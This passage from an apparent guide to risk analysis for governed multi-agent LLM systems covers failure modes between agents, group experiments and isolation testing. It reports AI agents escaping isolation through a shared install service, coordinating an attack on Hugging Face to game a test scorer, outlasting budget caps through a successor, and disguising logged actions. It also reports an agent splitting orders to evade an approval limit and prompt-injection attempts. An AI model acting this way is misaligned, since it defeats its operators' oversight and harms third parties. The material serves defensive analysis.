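Scoped delegation limits what an agent can do with someone else's authority, but it doesn't control what agents tell each other. For example, the records agent could answer a question about customers without using anyone else's authority.

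### Who can make the list

An analyst can complete these steps only for agents whose configuration the organisation can inspect. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report sorts systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who can list the tools | Who can impose limits | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation, for the whole system | The same organisation | How the agents will behave together |
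| Federated governance: several organisations accept a shared set of rules | Each organisation, for its own agents; the rules can require some disclosure | Each organisation, for its own agents; the shared agreement or platform, for what passes between them | How the others have configured their agents and what those agents are doing |
| Open environments: no authority governs all the agents | Each organisation, for its own agents only | Each organisation, for its own agents and what they connect to | Who runs the other agents, what they want from the exchange, and whether they are really separate |

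A system can change tier without anyone at the company deciding to change it. The shop's four agents fall under singular governance while people write the tickets. If a customer's own AI assistant starts writing them, the shop is dealing with an agent it can't inspect. An entry such as "text from anyone with an account" should therefore also cover other people's agents.

Under federated governance, a shared message format helps only if both sides give each field the same meaning. A field called "deadline" could mean the day the goods leave one company or the day they reach the other. The companies have to define such terms in their agreement, and they can run joint tests to check whether their agents apply the definitions.

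Agents from different companies can also affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations that adopted automatic pricing. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent, although the pricing programs had no direct contact. These programs weren't language models, but the case shows why the list of shared resources may need to include a market, since one program's price can influence another's next decision.

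In open environments, an analyst can't list the other agents' tools or even know how many parties are involved, because one party can register many identities. Hostile text is also common in some of these environments. Reid and colleagues report that researchers counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For now, it is safer for a company to give its agent very few powers than to rely on public systems that check identities and tools, because those systems are still immature.

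### Failures between agents

Even an organisation that governs every agent can't predict the system's behaviour from the agents' separate lists. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways agents under one organisation can fail together. The table gives the paper's hypothetical examples.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
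|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes the next agent's starting point | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others buy materials and book lorries to match |
| Communication failure | Sender and receiver interpret a message differently | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that it is repaired |
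| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same model make the same mistake | Five fraud-detection agents all miss a new kind of fraud |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt a shared answer without checking it | A planning group follows its first speaker and overlooks better ways to sell a product |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent doesn't allow for what the others know or will do | One agent orders extra games consoles while another raises their price by 250 per cent |
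| Mixed motives | Agents with different targets work against each other | One agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so another splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 |

In the games-console example, ordering stock and raising prices are both permitted, and either would make sense alone. An analyst could find this risk by asking STPA's question about timing for pairs of actions by different agents. If ten agents have eight actions each, there are 90 × 8 × 8 = 5,760 ordered pairs, and checking them at a minute each would take 96 hours. Checking only pairs that affect the same product, account or file makes the work manageable.

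Monoculture weakens the common safeguard of having several agents vote. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, but if they always make the same errors, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Real models fall between these two cases. According to Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

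### Experiments with groups

The 2026 report summarises several experiments in which groups of agents failed in ways that would be hard to predict from testing each agent alone. Barrak studied a system in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the work. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A company that assumed the critic would catch most mistakes would have overestimated the system's reliability.

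In another experiment, researchers added one persuasive, dishonest agent to a group debate. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30 per cent of the group moved towards a false answer. Testing the honest agents alone would not have shown how easily another agent could change their answers.

Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share a simulated resource, such as a fishery, that could renew itself if they took little enough. Given neutral instructions, the agents quickly used it up in most rounds. A test of one agent with its own fishery would leave out the competition between agents.

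A less controlled example comes from AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude Sonnet agent that was asked to look up the list created an empty file with its name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and all four searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

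The invented list was an ordinary error by one model. It looked like evidence because it was in the shared folder, so a list of each agent's actions would need to record which agents could create a file and which would rely on it. The agents used models from different companies, but this mixture didn't prevent the failure.

Groups do not always do worse than single agents, since a vote can correct individual errors. Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing a group with single agents that work on the same parts of the task. Both should have the same total budget, because five agents with five times the computing power could do better than one even if cooperation added nothing.

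### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to isolate each agent from the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. In less than a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

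The agents communicated through an internal service that OpenAI let them use to install software. The service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. An inventory of one agent would probably have listed the service as "install packages" and recorded what the agent could download. The analyst would have noticed the problem only by asking who else used the service and whether one user could see what another did there. With 1,200 agents, the service made 1,438,800 directed channels possible, one from each agent to every other agent.

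A separate list for each agent would also have missed three effects of the group:

- **Assignments.** One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 runs that METR chose at random, nine had received work that came from this agent, directly or through others. An agent needed only the message board to give another agent work.
- **Pooled results.** The group reached intermediate goals that its members couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but gave the others useful information.
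- **Work that outlasted a limit.** The agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a better-resourced successor as its own computing budget ran down, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports. A cap on each agent's budget therefore didn't cap the project.

The agents usually aimed to make the test's automatic scorer pass them. Many had tasks that unintended faults in the test made impossible. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. An analyst who judged the risk from the assigned task alone would have had little reason to list another company's systems as a possible target. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

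METR's account is unusually detailed, but it has limits. Two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had records of about 1,300 runs. The records were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The data was also missing some of the communication from the agents being studied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it.

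The records were not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of those METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. An organisation that compares logs with its inventory should therefore store the logs where the agents can't affect them.

The incident shows that agents can create a connection their operator doesn't know about, and that giving each agent its own sandbox isn't enough if the sandboxes share a service. It doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would organise themselves as these did. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents were also taking a hacking test that many of them couldn't pass honestly.

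### Isolation and agent identity

Isolation removes connections that the agents don't need. The kitchen shop could give its records agent and supplier agent separate folders, accounts and software stores. The analyst should then test the separation by having one agent leave a harmless random code in every shared service it can reach and checking whether the other agent can find any of the codes. Testing each service is much quicker than testing every pair of agents, but it can't reveal a connection through a service that nobody listed.

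Complete isolation is impossible if the agents have to work together, but the shop can limit their messages to typed data, such as a product number and a count of returns. This can prevent misunderstandings as well as leaks. In an example from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, an assistant asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney but omits the departure airport. If the request is free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. If the assistant has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent finds the airport field empty and asks which airport to use.

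Agent identity means giving each running agent its own identifier, linked to a person or team responsible for it. If all the shop's agents use one account, nobody can tell from the log which agent sent an email, and disabling the account stops them all. Separate identities solve both problems and let a service apply different limits to the triage agent and the refund agent.

An agent's identity is useful only where software attaches it to the action. On the unsanctioned message board, the agents used names they had chosen themselves. METR first thought one of those names referred to a phase of a project, and learned only during its third visit to OpenAI that the name belonged to an agent. Identifiers also can't point to a single culprit when harm results from many reasonable actions. In the games-console example, the log would correctly show which agent ordered the stock and which raised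 the price, but neither action alone caused the loss.

### Testing the whole system

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report recommends four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real consequences:

1. **Simulation and probing:** the agents face simplified problems in a virtual setting.
2. **Sandboxed testing:** they work under realistic conditions, fully cut off from real systems.
3. **Pilot:** they do a limited amount of real work, with extra safeguards and more human supervision.
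4. **Full deployment:** they do the whole job, while people monitor for known failures and look for new ones.

Simulation is the main way to find failures between agents before they do damage. The organisation should use the same models, prompts, tools and shared services it plans to deploy, and run each test many times because results vary. It can introduce a fault, such as a false figure from the records agent, and see whether the other agents correct it or pass it on. For the shop, a good test would put an instruction on a manufacturer's page and check whether a fictional customer's address reaches an outside mailbox.

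The number of agents matters as much as their configuration. Suppose each agent independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding an unintended channel. A simulation with ten agents has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but in a deployment of 10,000, at least one agent is almost certain to find it. That agent may then share it with the others. A company that plans to run thousands of agents therefore can't rely on a small simulation, and a full-sized one may be too expensive.

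The 2025 report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the difference between simulation and reality. If the system fails in 2 per cent of simulated runs and the factor is five, the company should plan for a failure rate of 10 per cent. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement, and the method does not work if no run fails, because the product is zero. The company should then start from the highest failure rate consistent with the result. After 100 independent runs without a failure, that rate is about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so with a factor of five the company should plan for about 15 per cent.

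An organisation can't accurately simulate another organisation's agents without its help. Companies under federated governance can agree to test their agents together. In an open environment, a company can only build plausible substitutes for the other agents, including hostile ones, and its test results depend on how well it guesses their behaviour.

A pilot removes some of the guesswork, but the extra supervision can hide failures, because people may correct a misunderstanding before it spreads. The shop should record every correction staff make and reduce supervision gradually, in line with the Five Eyes agencies' advice to extend autonomy in stages. If employees had to correct one in 20 messages between the triage and refund agents during the pilot, about the same share would go uncorrected once they stopped checking.
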